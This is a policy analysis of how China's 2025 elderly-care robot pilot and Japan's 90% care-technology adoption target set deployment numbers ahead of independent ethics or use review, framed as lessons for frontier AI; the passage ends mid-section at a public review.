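# Deployment targets set by industrial policy before safety review: care technology for older people and its lessons for AI

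## What does it mean to set a deployment target before a safety review?

Care technology is equipment that helps frail older people or the staff who look after them. It includes hoists, powered suits for lifting, motorised walking aids, sensors that report when someone has left bed, companion machines and software for care records. Japanese officials call many of these devices *care robots*, a term for anything that senses, decides and acts to help a carer or resident. Even a pressure sensor under a mattress counts as a robot under this definition.

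Governments in China, Japan and the European Union have promoted such devices with subsidies, research funding and *pilots*, which are limited deployments that the organisers present as tests before wider use. These programmes often set a target, such as a number of households or a share of care homes to reach by a given year. Governments may set the target before anyone has judged whether the devices suit the people who will live with them. How often that happened, and what followed, also matters for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments can set similar targets for it.

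### Why governments hurry

China had 323.38 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, 23.0% of its population, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That number has grown by more than 100 million in a decade (Caixin, *China's Elderly Population Tops 323 Million as Aging Pressures Mount*, 2026). In 2025 it rose by 13 million, while the working-age population (aged 16 to 59 in China) shrank by 6.6 million, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), a bulletin of BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Fu's *Financing aging society becomes key priority* (2026) reports a projection that over-60s will make up 27.8% of the population by 2030.

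Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2026), in *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* ("Trends in care technology policy"), put the care workforce at about 2.15 million in 2022 and estimated that the country will need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, or 570,000 more. Prefectures calculate their needs from the volume of services that municipalities plan, and the ministry adds up the results. The actual shortage in 2040 will depend on pay, recruitment and changes in the work itself. Unseen Japan's *Why Foreign Workers Have Become Essential to Japan’s Elderly Care System* reports that the workforce fell by about 29,000 in 2023, its first annual fall, to 2.126 million. That is nearly 600,000 below the estimated need for 2040. The official population projection shows the number of people aged 15 to 64 falling from 75.1 million in 2020 to 62.1 million in 2040, so care homes will be recruiting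 from a much smaller pool.

*Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze et al., 2025) cites hospital nurses who thought it nearly impossible to keep patients with dementia from falling without one-to-one supervision around the clock, which no health system has the staff to provide. If a bed sensor does prevent falls, each month of delay leads to injuries that could have been avoided. But a shortage of carers is not evidence that a given device works.

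The motive is also partly commercial. In *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported a forecast that the country's market for elderly-care service robots would pass 10 billion yuan (about 1.5 billion US dollars) that year. The forecast came from the China Software Testing Center, which also helps organise the government's robot pilot.

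### The terms

*Industrial policy* is a government's effort to build up a chosen industry through money, purchasing, standards or help in finding customers. The Chinese robot pilot is an example. The notice that launched it, *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知* (Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Ministry of Civil Affairs, 2025), requires applicants to estimate how many units they will place, and for how much revenue, in the three years after the pilot ends, information a safety regulator would have little reason to request.

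A *deployment target* is a number of devices, sites or users, or a share of providers, that a government wants to reach by a set date. Japan's ministry wants the share of care providers that use digital systems or care robots to rise from 29% in 2023 to 50% in 2026 and 90% in 2029. That share is an *adoption rate*, the share of providers that use at least one device of a given kind, so a home with one sensor counts the same as a home with a sensor in every room.

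A *deployment floor* is the minimum number of installations a project must reach to complete a programme. In the Chinese pilot, at least 200 units of a home product must be placed in at least 200 households and stay in use for at least six months. For products that serve communities or institutions, the minimum is 20 units in 20 communities or 20 care homes. A government that misses its target may only be embarrassed, but a company that has placed 150 home robots and begun to doubt them must still place 50 more to complete the programme.

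A *safety gate* is a check that a product or provider must pass before use may begin or expand, run by someone who can refuse approval. Japan has one at the point where technology starts to replace staff. Certain care homes may apply to lower their *staffing ratio*, the legal minimum number of staff for a given number of residents, from 1 to 0.9 for every three residents who need care. They must first try the new arrangement for at least three months at normal staffing, have a committee that includes front-line staff confirm from data that care has not suffered, and submit the data to the authority that licenses them. The gate applies only to the staffing cut, so a home can buy the sensors and start using them without passing it.

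A *vulnerable user* is a person who is less able to refuse, notice or report harm because of frailty, dementia, age or dependence on carers. An example is a resident with advanced dementia who does not know there is a sensor under the mattress.

A government can announce a deployment target in January and still hold back every device until a safety review in June, in which case the order does little damage by itself. The order begins to matter when the target has a deadline and the review does not, or when a provider loses money by missing the target but loses nothing by skipping the review. A target can also come first more literally, when the safety evidence comes from the installations that count towards it.

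### Three checks that people confuse

Arguments about whether anyone "reviewed" a care device tend to confuse product approval, research ethics review and review of use. Suppose a care home puts a pressure sensor under the mattress of a woman with dementia to alert a nurse when she sits up.

*Product approval* settles whether a company may sell the sensor. Testers check whether it overheats, whether the alarm sounds and whether strangers can get at the data. They consider the woman in the bed only as a type of customer. The two Chinese ministries require this kind of check. Applicants must deal with electrical faults, mechanical defects, battery safety, data privacy and bad interaction between person and machine, and must obtain the compulsory certificates for their type of product.

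*Research ethics review* decides whether investigators may use a care device in a study of an older person. A committee independent of the investigators weighs the risk to her against the value of what they hope to learn, and asks who consented and how. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a 2025 review of studies with wearable devices, reports advice to seek consent again at regular intervals, because a participant who has forgotten why she agreed may become frightened at being watched and break the equipment. It also describes the case in which she wants the device off and her carer wants it on. But a committee normally sees only projects classed as research. A company that places 200 robots in 200 homes and records faults and satisfaction scores is doing something very like a study, but if everyone involved calls it product validation, it may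 never reach a committee.

*Review of use* decides whether this sensor should go under this woman's mattress, in this home, with these staff on duty at night. The answer can change even if the device doesn't. Lahr and colleagues point out that whether a technology is justifiable may depend on how much data it gathers, whether the data identify the person and who keeps them. It also matters whether the nurse who responds helps the woman to the toilet or sends her back to bed. The review should consider accuracy too. On one geriatric ward, 32% of a mattress sensor's bed-exit alarms were false, and in nursing homes more than 50% of alarms from radar fall detectors were false. A sensor with that many false alarms can be legal to sell but a poor choice for a floor with one nurse.

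Xinhua reported that a government-funded programme in one district of the Chinese city of Hefei has put door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone, most of them 80 or over. A community worker gets an alert if a door has not moved for 24 hours. Elsewhere in the city, a community centre has a robot that films older people's faces, eyes and small movements and writes a report on their mental state. Both the sensors and the robot could have every available certificate, but whether a machine should judge a person's mind from her face is a much harder question than whether a community worker should know that a door has stayed shut since yesterday.

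Review of use is the check that institutions are least equipped to do. Lahr and colleagues write that hospitals and nursing homes lack the resources to evaluate the ethics of each case, and that the same shortage means they cannot do without sensors. They propose standing rules instead, such as using a sensor only where benefit is likely, keeping as little data as possible and reassessing when the patient's health changes. They also recommend that unobtrusive sensors become a clinical standard for people with dementia, above all those at high risk of falling. This is a bold recommendation given the evidence they describe. Sensors are widely used, but most of the studies they found either show only that the technology functions, without testing it on people with dementia or measuring what happened to patients, or include too few falls to prove much. Preliminary results suggest that sensors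 could halve the number of falls, which would support the recommendation if confirmed.

### Why older people in care are a hard case

Dementia is so common in care homes that the question of consent concerns most residents. *To bill or not to bill*, a comparison of 168 German nursing homes, found that an average of 59% of residents in one group of homes and 54% in the other had a dementia diagnosis. *A Nationwide Survey of Dementia Prevalence in Long-Term Care Facilities in Taiwan* found 87.1%. Some of the gap is probably due to method, because the Taiwanese team examined 4,765 residents themselves and counted very mild cases, while the German homes reported diagnoses.

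*Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, a study of alerts for missing people, notes that a diagnosis does not by itself show that a person cannot decide. Assessors should judge capacity when the person is least confused, and again as the illness advances. The difficulty comes when the person can no longer decide even with help. *Toward better technology for social health in dementia*, a 2026 review, includes a recommendation that carers not monitor people with dementia without their consent. Lahr and colleagues agree for competent patients, and hold that staff must turn the sensor off if the patient refuses. If a patient has advanced dementia and cannot see her own risk of falling, they would involve her relatives and install the sensor without her consent, because she would presumably want it. The two positions differ over the residents whom sensors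 are meant to protect. A government that sets a monitoring target in effect takes the second position for thousands of people, whether or not anybody discussed it.

A resident also depends on the buyer. The home that chooses the device usually houses her, feeds her, employs the people who answer the alarm and writes the record of what went wrong. She keeps a little control over a wearable device, since she can take it off. If the sensor is in the ceiling, she can only refuse it at the outset or stay out of its range, which is hard in her own bedroom. Lahr and colleagues note that the manufacturer will usually write terms of use that pass as much responsibility as possible to the user.

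Some harm also goes unreported. American nursing homes must record serious falls in their assessments of residents, and the government uses those records to publish fall rates that families can look up when they choose a home. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) compared the assessments with hospital bills, which the homes do not control. In the year to June 2023, it counted 42,864 such falls among residents enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and about 18,000 of them were missing from the assessments. Of the residents who fell, 1,911 died in hospital, and 63% had a cognitive impairment, according to the law firm AGG's summary, *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were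 the least likely to have reported the falls that the inspectors checked, so a low rate was often a sign of poor reporting.

Abuse is even harder to count. WHO's *Abuse of older people* (2024) estimates that 64.2% of staff in institutions admitted to some form of abuse in the past year. There are not enough data to estimate the overall rate reported by residents and their relatives.

These numbers cover falls and abuse in general, not incidents involving robots. They matter here because reports of an injury from a lifting machine, or of a fall that a sensor missed, would usually also depend on a resident who may not be able to describe it and a home that has reasons not to report it. Sensors could help because they keep their own logs. Lahr and colleagues mention that such records might expose mistakes and protect patients from abuse, but whether they do depends on who can read them.

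### Five questions for every programme

The programmes in China, Japan and Europe differ too much to compare by size or budget, but the same five questions apply to each of them:

1. What number does the programme have to reach, and by when?
2. Who receives money for reaching it?
3. What must somebody show first?
4. Who can stop it?
5. What does anyone measure afterwards?

The wording of a deployment target decides what counts as success. A target for the share of providers with a device rewards first purchases, while a target for the number of units rewards volume. Neither measures whether the devices are in use. The money attached to a target shows how seriously to take it. Japan's care insurance pays homes an *add-on payment*, an extra sum for meeting a condition, if they use monitoring devices or similar technology and report on the results. This gives managers a reason to buy that a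 ministry's target alone does not.

The common claim that no ethics review existed can be tested by looking at what somebody must show before deployment. An *ethics review* is an independent judgement on whether the risks, consent and benefits of a use are acceptable to the people exposed. These programmes did have some checks. The Chinese ministries insist on certificates, safety staff and incident reports. Japan requires residential homes to set up a committee on residents' safety, quality of care and the burden on staff, with three years' grace to do it. Neither country's requirements amount to an ethics review, because a certificate covers only the product and the Japanese committee belongs to the home, so it is not independent. The Chinese notice does not mention ethics review or the older person's consent. It does oblige projects to follow the existing rules of the sector and the premises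 concerned, and a hospital or university partner may well have had its own committee. The notice is therefore good evidence that the ministries did not ask for a review, but much weaker evidence that nobody carried one out. The claim has to be tested programme by programme, and each test has to specify which kind of check it means.

The power to stop a programme does little to protect people if it can be used only after someone is injured. The Chinese ministries can end a company's part in the pilot after an accident, or if it leaves a serious hazard uncorrected. In Japan, an outside panel of experts picks the products that qualify for subsidy and can re-examine a product when doubts arise about its safety or effectiveness. Readers can check the record to see whether either body has ever used these powers.

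The outcomes a programme measures afterwards show whose interests its designers had in mind. Japanese homes that claim the add-on payment must report changes in residents' well-being, staff working hours and staff leave. The ministry suggests measuring well-being with the WHO-5, a short standard questionnaire. The Chinese application form has boxes for a project's expected results: units in use, number of users, share of units that break down, user satisfaction, new technical standards, and the number of users the company hopes to reach within a year of the pilot's end. It has no box for injuries, which go into incident reports that the companies write themselves.

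## What does China's elderly-care robot pilot require?

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Ministry of Civil Affairs dated their notice for the elderly-care robot pilot 26 May 2025 and published it on 9 June. The pilot runs from 2025 to 2027. Participating companies must meet fixed minimum deployment targets, and over the same period the ministries encourage them to help write the standards for evaluating the robots.

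SMM's *Two departments* (2025), an English translation by the data firm Shanghai Metals Market, covers only the main text. The Chinese original has three attachments: a list of suggested uses, an application form, and a blank table for provinces to rank their candidates. Most of the detail on dementia and on what the ministries intend to measure is in the attachments.

### Who may apply and who selects

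The ministries take applications from consortia because they want robot makers to develop products together with the people who will use them. They encourage robot companies, makers of assistive devices, universities, research institutes and care providers to team up. An organisation may lead only one project and may join up to three others as a partner. Applicants must already have a product or a working solution and the capacity to mass-produce it. They must also have gone three years without major accidents, lawbreaking or bad credit records.

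Provincial departments for industry and civil affairs had to check the applications with the help of experts, rank them and send them to Beijing by 10 July 2025. Two departments, one responsible for the equipment industry and the other for elderly care, jointly appointed an expert panel, which then assessed the candidates. The National Health Commission, which had co-signed the government's earlier plans for smart elderly care, did not sign this notice.

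On 13 June, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025) forwarded the notice and asked for applications by 27 June. The same day, Guangdong's industry and civil affairs departments (2025) told their cities to mobilise every eligible organisation, review the applications strictly and deliver them by 30 June. Two weeks is little time to assemble a consortium and write a safety plan, let alone put the project before an independent committee. A committee could still have reviewed a project later, because the winners had two years to finish.

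### What a project must deliver

The table sets the floors beside the safeguards that apply at each stage.

| Stage | What the project owes | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A product, and the capacity for mass production | Tests and compulsory certificates; a safety plan that covers loss of function, electrical, mechanical and battery faults, bad interaction between person and machine, and data privacy |
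| Trial of a home product | At least 200 units in at least 200 households, for at least six months | Safety staff with regular training; prompt reports on the causes of incidents and the remedies; a project report every two months |
| Trial of a community or institutional product | At least 20 units in at least 20 communities or 20 care institutions, for at least six months | The same |
| End of the two years | The results promised in the application | Experts check documents, test the technology and make spot checks on site |
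| Any time | | Removal after an accident, a serious breach of the law or a public scandal, or for a serious hazard left uncorrected |

Each selected project must meet its own minimum, but the notice sets no national total and does not require any care home to take a robot. The ministries chose 32 projects. If each had one product and deployed only the minimum, the pilot would put between 640 and 6,400 robots into use, depending on how many projects were for private homes. For comparison, China had 7.679 million elderly-care beds at the end of 2025.

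The ministries set how many machines a company must deploy and how long the trial must last, but not how many hours a machine must run, how many of the 200 must still be working at the end, or how frail the users must be. A company could meet the minimum with the 200 fittest and most willing households it can find, then sell the product to people who are frailer and less willing. Even a well-chosen 200 would be too few to reveal a rare injury.

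Applicants also make their own commitments on the form, where they must divide the work into quarterly tasks with measurable goals and explain how outsiders will verify the results, for instance through third-party testing. They must also provide a comparison of conditions before and after the product arrives. Some projects may therefore produce useful evidence about care, although each applicant chooses what to compare. The legal representative of every member then signs a pledge to "meet or exceed the expected targets" and accepts full legal responsibility for breaking it. The pledge adds to the pressure that the floor already puts on a company with doubts about its product.

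The reward is mostly publicity. The ministries promise to show successful products on their websites and on two national platforms that help sellers find buyers. They will also support exemplary projects, defined as those that solve a pressing need, use advanced technology and have a model that others can copy. The definition does not include a good safety record. The notice includes no funding, but the ministries encourage provinces to give their candidates money and other help.

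Local funding of this kind already exists outside the pilot. Under *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明* (rules for rewarding the first trial and first use of new robots), Beijing's industry bureau offers up to 500,000 yuan for the first use of an engineering prototype in a real setting. The applicant needs a test report from an accredited laboratory and may not own more than 20% of the customer. These conditions guard against faulty machines and fake sales. The scheme covers all kinds of robots, so its conditions were not written with frail users in mind.

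### What the safeguards can catch

The certificates come before the trial, so they can keep a product out of it. Companies state on the form whether the product needs a medical device registration or another compulsory certificate, and whether they can obtain it before the first unit goes into use.

The safeguards weaken once the robots are in place. Companies must write a report every two months, but they only have to keep it on file for inspection, not publish it. They must also promptly report the causes of safety incidents, but an accident ends a participant's place in the pilot. The notice does not define "accident", and under its rules a company that reports an injury within the hour fares no better than one that hides it. The company best placed to know about an injury therefore has the most to lose by reporting it. American nursing homes, under milder pressure, left 43% of serious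 falls out of their records.

The ministries also ask participating robot makers and care providers to work together to help write standards for products and services, and criteria for judging safety, reliability, cost and suitability for older people.

Chen Kaiyan, secretary-general of the China Community Development Association, made a good argument for doing it in this order in an interview with 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics trade newspaper. She argued that engineers don't know what carers need and care providers can't reach the engineers, so a scheme that makes both responsible gives the care side a say while the product is still being developed. Much of what matters in helping someone out of a chair, such as where to apply force and how fast, becomes clear only when a person tries it.

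That justifies early trials in real homes, but not starting with 200 households. A project could learn most of this from ten and write a draft standard before adding the rest. The notice allows a company to do this, but nobody has to approve the move from ten to 200.

### Dementia is in the notice, consent is not

The list of uses has 29 entries, the last of which is "other". Dementia care appears under all three settings. For private homes, the ministries suggest early screening with sensors the person does not notice. Software would judge their cognition from visual attention, speech, movements around the home, infrared eye tracking and the emotion in their voice. Other entries for people with dementia include preventing wandering and falls, "psychological intervention" and memory training. In care institutions, a robot would respond to aggressive speech by changing the subject.

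Several of the other uses involve close physical contact. Robots would lift, turn and wash people, help them use the toilet, and feed those who can't feed themselves. A fault in the robot can injure someone who can't move out of the way.

The notice and its attachments never use the words for consent (同意) or ethics (伦理). They list privacy among the design risks that companies must consider and mention it again in the entry on bathing robots. They use "voluntary" only for organisations that choose to apply. *Elderly care gets robot trial boost* (Cheng, 2025), a China Daily report, mentions "volunteering families", and a company probably could not place a robot in a private home against the family's wishes. But the notice sets out no procedure for asking the older person, and does not specify who decides when that person has dementia and a relative wants the robot. Other Chinese rules on research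 and personal data may fill part of this gap.

The ministries could have anticipated the problem. In the month of the launch, the science ministry's newspaper, 科技日报 (2025), quoted Li Bohan, an AI researcher at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who asked whether older people could get used to entrusting their bodily privacy to a machine and who would be liable when the machine's decision conflicts with a human's. Six months later, *Robotics, AI innovations put elderly care on fast track* (Zhou, Guo and Chen, 2025) reported that Li Zhucui, a sociologist in Heilongjiang, thought smart devices still needed to become easier to use and better adapted for people with dementia or severe disabilities. The first entries on the ministries' list would serve these groups.

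### From model districts to installed machines

The pilot grew out of a decade of demonstration programmes. In *关于开展国家智能养老物联网应用示范工程的通知* (a notice on connected sensors for elderly care), the Ministry of Civil Affairs (2014) picked seven care homes to try fall detection, bed monitoring, behaviour analysis and systems to stop people with dementia from wandering off. The ministry already listed the growth of the sensor industry among its aims, alongside older people's rights and needs.

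The health commission and the two ministries behind the robot pilot followed with national action plans for the "smart health and elderly-care industry", one for 2017–2020 and another for 2021–2025. In their official explanation of the second plan, *智慧健康养老产业发展行动计划（2021-2025年）（政策解读）* (2021), they said the first had led to more products, a basic system of standards and new types of business. They also admitted that there were still too few products and care services made too little use of them.

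Under these plans, the government chose model organisations and hoped that others would copy them. 深圳市工业和信息化局's *2021年智慧健康养老应用试点示范申报指南* (2021), an application guide circulated by Shenzhen's industry bureau, gives the selection criteria. Companies needed strong innovation and a mature business model, industrial parks needed a marked effect on the local economy, and neighbourhoods needed wide participation and visible results.

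The "Robot+" action plan, *“机器人+”应用行动实施方案*, which the 2025 notice cites as one of its foundations, introduced numerical targets for robots themselves. By 2025 it aimed to reach at least 100 new robot applications and at least 200 model uses across ten priority fields, and to double the density of robots in manufacturing from its 2020 level. A model use is an example for others to follow, so one at a single good site could count as much as one at a hundred sites.

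On 30 December 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on reforming elderly care. According to Xinhua's *China to promote use of humanoid robots for elderly care* (2025), the guidelines called for developing humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and AI for older people, and systems that warn of dangers in the home. The pilot notice came five months later and set deployment numbers. A project under the 2021 guide succeeded by becoming a model, but one under the 2025 notice must also have 200 units in people's homes, or 20 in communities or institutions.

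### The selected projects

The ministries published their list of 32 projects on 11 September 2025, according to *智慧养老新时代来临* (2025), a note by the investment-data firm RimeData. Counted from that date, the two-year pilot runs to September 2027.

Press accounts from 2026 do not report the pilot's results. In October, Xinhua described sensors in Hefei and smart mattresses in Shanghai, and *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) described a care home in Wuzhen where one carer with a mobile shower system can now bathe a bedridden resident, a job that used to take two. Neither gives the number of pilot units installed, how many broke down or whether anyone was hurt. In the June interview, Chen Kaiyan said the pilot would yield validated products by 2027 and listed three matters that had to be settled first: who would maintain the machines, who would pay for them and what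 the ethical norms should be.

On 26 May 2026, a year after the date on the pilot notice, the industry ministry's software and integrated circuit centre, which supports the pilot, released a study of the whole care-robot industry. According to CCTV's *养老服务机器人如何走进千家万户?* (2026), the study found that some products put demonstration ahead of everyday experience, and that long-term use was low as a result. Standards were not yet uniform. Li Mengwei, who runs the centre's robot testing division, told CCTV that a fairly complete care robot often costs several hundred thousand yuan. Li also said the industry still found it difficult to decide where to draw the "red lines" for electrical safety, stable movement and data privacy.

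The study did not single out the 32 projects, so it can't show that any of them was unsafe. It does show that the body that helps to run the pilot regarded basic safety limits as unsettled a year after the pilot began and eight months after the ministries chose the projects. The industry ministry has had a standards framework for humanoid robots and "embodied" AI (AI that acts through a body) since 2026 (环球网, 2026). Such a framework organises the standards to be developed, and much of the detailed work may remain to be done.

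A separate state research project follows a similar pattern. Guangming Online's *敬老院来了个“新护工”* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors at a Beijing care home watched a two-armed robot open doors, switch on lights, hand over objects, tidy a table, water plants and respond to a call for help from a resident simulating an emergency. The project passed its mid-term check, and its plan requires a demonstration in at least ten care institutions. The robot's builders cite an average of 50,000 hours between failures for its joints, but that figure doesn't measure how often the robot misunderstands a confused resident.

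### The November 2026 plan

On 23 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, published a plan for services for older people and young children with the civil affairs ministry, the health commission and the education ministry. By 2030, 73% of beds in elderly-care institutions should be nursing beds, for people who need hands-on care. Community care facilities should cover 70% of communities. Global Times' *China unveils plan to boost childcare, elderly care services with AI, robotics* (2026) reports that the government also wants to renovate 2,000 outdated public care homes.

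The plan promotes AI agents, service robots, wearable devices and exoskeletons, and supports areas where older people can try them out, but it gives no number for any of these. It does set numerical goals for beds and renovations. *国家发展改革委等部门：到2030年养老机构护理型床位占比达到73%* (周, 2026) reports that the commission's head had announced those goals in March. Without a target for robots, local officials have one less reason to install machines in a hurry.

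Other policies may still set a deployment target. A plan by fourteen government departments for the rehabilitation-device industry in 2026–2028 covers care robots. China Policy's *rehabilitation device industry to support healthy ageing* reports that the plan sets quantitative targets and that its aims include wider adoption. The government also funds equipment. Phoenix Finance (2026), in *事关“一老一小”，国务院同意，养老托育新政发布*, reports that special government bonds helped public care homes replace about 110,000 pieces of equipment in 2026. That figure covers equipment in general, so it is not a count of robots.

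According to Xinhua's summary, the November plan calls for stronger supervision of safety and prices and for local governments to evaluate results. In *小螺号｜不追人形网红，养老机器人要走务实路线* (2026), Beijing News commentator Cheng Zijiao welcomed the plan's condition that products be "suitable for elderly-care settings" and made a more specific proposal, that care homes judge a purchase by how much staff use the machine after installation. Cheng's test is whether, in a few years, a night-shift carer has a machine she is willing to switch on every day and knows whom to call when it breaks.

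## How did Japan arrive at a 90% adoption target for care technology?

Japanese officials were promoting care robots long before China's pilot, and at first they wanted safety standards to come before sales. In March 2009, The Japan Times (2009) reported a government panel's forecast that robots would be giving care in Japanese households within five years. Industry ministry officials wanted to create a market for the robots and thought it essential for a neutral third party to set the safety standards. A government-backed research agency planned to start a five-year project on safety technology that April.

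Since then the government has moved from forecasts to numerical goals. The 90% adoption goal for 2029 dates from December 2023.

### From chosen tasks to a national strategy

In 2012 Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare and its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry drew up a list of priority areas for care robots, which they revised in 2014 and 2017. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) dates the subsidies for developing these robots to April 2013. The two ministries paid for work on particular tasks, such as moving a resident from bed to wheelchair.

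*New Robot Strategy* (2015), by the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, a body within the cabinet, had a much wider scope. It opened with a section on Japan as a "robotics superpower". An English summary by the Cabinet Secretariat (2015) listed nursing and medical care as one of five fields in which the government would set goals for 2020. According to Eggleston and colleagues, the goals for care included raising from 60% to 80% the share of people who want to use robots when they provide care, and lowering care workers' risk of back pain by using robots for transfers.

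The 80% goal was a target for opinion, so a government could meet it with better machines or better advertising, even if no care home bought anything. The back-pain goal was closer to what carers needed. In the same year, the central government began giving prefectures money they could use to subsidise robot purchases.

Even so, the robots spread slowly. Kitajima (2021) judged that development and adoption were going poorly, partly because of price and technical problems. In the 2022 financial year, 30.0% of residential providers had monitoring devices and 10.2% had equipment to support care work, such as systems for collecting and sharing residents' records.

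### The December 2023 indicators

In 2023 a council on digital reform, chaired by the prime minister, took up the problem. In a paper for its second meeting, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reported that some providers had become more productive but that their practices had not spread widely. The ministry proposed subsidies, extra payments, more flexible staffing rules for the most advanced providers, and clear indicators to track progress. The indicators under consideration covered advice centres, devices, providers' efforts to improve productivity, overtime, leave and staffing levels, but not residents' health or safety.

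The government settled the indicators that December. These are the main ones for providers and staff:

| Indicator | 2023 | 2026 | 2029 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers using ICT or care robots | 29% | 50% | 90% | 90% or more |
| Change in staffing levels (rise in residents per worker) | starting point | 1.3% | 8.1% | 33.2% |
| Staff turnover per year | 15.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% | no higher than the average for all industries |
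| Paid leave taken per year | 7.4 days | 8.4 days | 10.9 days | at least the average for all industries |
| Overtime per month | 6.4 hours | no increase | no increase | no increase |

The staffing row is hard to read, and officials have since explained it with an example. A typical special nursing home, where frail people usually live until they die, has one worker for every two residents. A 33.2% rise in residents per worker would bring that to about 2.7, so a home with 100 residents would go from 50 full-time-equivalent workers to 37 or 38. The figure agrees with another indicator in the same table, under which the most advanced providers should cut total working time by 25%. If each resident takes a quarter less working time, one worker can look after a third more residents.

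The average special nursing home could reach 2.7 residents per worker without a change in the law, which allows three. But the indicator also covers private homes with care services, which already average 2.6. The same rise there would give about 3.5, which exceeds even the relaxed limit of 3.3 for certain homes.

The schedule leaves about three quarters of the change until after 2029. According to the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), the average across the three kinds of home stayed between 2.2 and 2.3 residents per worker from the 2015 financial year to 2022, while prefectures were already subsidising robots. The 2040 figure is therefore not a continuation of a trend. The robots may still have been useful, since a home may use a device to make the work easier without cutting staff.

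### Which indicators concern residents?

No indicator in the table measures what happens to residents, such as falls, injuries, their well-being or the time staff spend with them. Of the indicators, staffing affects residents most directly, but a rise in residents per worker counts as progress even if their care gets worse.

One row of the table tracks the share of providers that have set up a safety committee, but it still had no percentages when the ministry reprinted the table in June 2026. A percentage would matter less for residential homes, which must all have a committee once their grace period ends. The row also covers other services, though, and the government has given a figure for their devices but none for their committees.

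In slides from January 2026, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省) defined productivity in care as using technology to reduce the burden on staff, then spending the time saved on direct care, so that residents and staff have more time together. Homes must report on residents' well-being to receive the add-on payment, but this reporting is not a national goal.

The definition and the staffing indicator also conflict over how to use the time saved. A home that saves an hour on night rounds can spend it at the bedside or run the shift with fewer people, but not both. Because Japan is short of hundreds of thousands of carers, the home may have to do the latter. The government can use the table to see whether homes are running with fewer staff, but not whether residents received any of the time saved.

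### What counts as adoption

Officials confirmed at the public review in June 2025 that any one device, even software for care records, is enough for a provider to count towards the 90%. They called 50% and 90% high goals and said the immediate aim was to get providers to use some kind of device.

The category has widened. The first priority lists covered only robots, while the 2023 indicator covers "ICT, care robots and the like". In 2024 the two ministries renamed their list of priority areas from robots to "care technology" and added support for rehabilitation, nutrition and dementia care. The broader category makes sense, because a tablet that saves a nurse from copying notes three times may help her more than a powered suit. But it also makes the 90% target much easier to reach than it would have been for robots alone.

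Officials calculate the adoption rate from claims for a wage supplement that providers can receive if they meet conditions on the working environment. The figure therefore relies on providers' own paperwork rather than inspections of care homes, and it doesn't measure how often anyone uses the devices.

Prefectures have copied this approach. The government began publishing each prefecture's progress on an online dashboard in September 2024. Consultants surveyed all 47 prefectures for 厚生労働省's *都道府県における生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び普及支援（中央管理事業）並びに2025年日本国際博覧会設営等事業 事業報告書* (2026), a report on the prefectures' productivity work, and asked the five highest and five lowest on the dashboard about their results. By the end of 2025, 24 prefectures had set their own indicators. Of the 23 that gave details, 18 measured how many providers had adopted technology and none measured how many were using it, though the questionnaire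 offered that option.

Prefectural officials also told the consultants that their own adoption figures often differed from those on the dashboard. Providers and prefectures don't share a definition of care technology, so local surveys can't easily be compared with the national figure or with each other. The ministry now plans standard definitions and a national questionnaire for the prefectures. It will keep these separate from the dashboard, so they will not change the headline figure.

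### The labour-saving plan of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省) published a plan to promote investment in labour-saving equipment in care. The ministry adopted the December 2023 indicators and explained the reason for them more directly, saying that care services may have to run with fewer staff than they have now. The government intends to concentrate its support on the years up to 2029, when the 90% target is due. It wants care work to take at least 20% less working time by 2040.

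The plan also shows which tasks the ministry thought technology could already make easier. It sorts care work into ten kinds of task and describes three levels of provider. The average provider has labour-saving technology for only one kind of task, which covers keeping records, writing documents and claiming payment. Providers at the middle level, the benchmark, also use it for personnel administration, communication between staff, night rounds and exchanging data with other providers. Only providers at the top level, which the ministry describes as an example to aim for, use it to help with toileting, meals, bathing and lifting.

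A provider could therefore reach the benchmark, and count towards the 90%, without any machine for the heaviest physical work. Lifting was among the first tasks for which the government subsidised robots in 2013, and back pain was one of the reasons for the 2015 strategy.

### The public review

Six days later, six outside experts questioned ministry officials at a public review of one of the programmes behind these goals. The programme had a budget of 320 million yen (about two million US dollars) for developing and testing care technology. It included a new office to help start-ups bring products to market, and the office's website had opened the day before the review. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare published a transcript of the 51-minute session.

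The officials proposed to judge the start-up office in the long run by the number of products it helped to launch or improve. One member asked whether the programme was meant to build an industry or to relieve care workers, because the answer would decide how to spend the money. The member said that to build an industry, the government should help Japanese companies compete with foreign products without subsidies, but to relieve care workers, it should pay for machines even if nobody made a profit. The member found it hard to tell whether this was a health ministry programme or an industry ministry one.

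The officials answered that care came first. Their main aim was for providers to keep services going with fewer workers, and industry mattered because it had to make the equipment. They defended counting launches by saying that the office could influence how many products providers had to choose from, whereas relief for staff came later and also depended on other programmes.

This is a fair point, since a start-up office that helps to launch a good lifting aid has done its job even if care homes can't afford it. But a launch can serve the company without making any carer's work easier. The member returned to this problem and insisted that the programme should also measure how much the burden on staff had fallen. Another member warned that people running a large programme can lose sight of its purpose and pursue the intermediate steps instead. The officials agreed to consider changing their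 measures.

Other members questioned the figures themselves:

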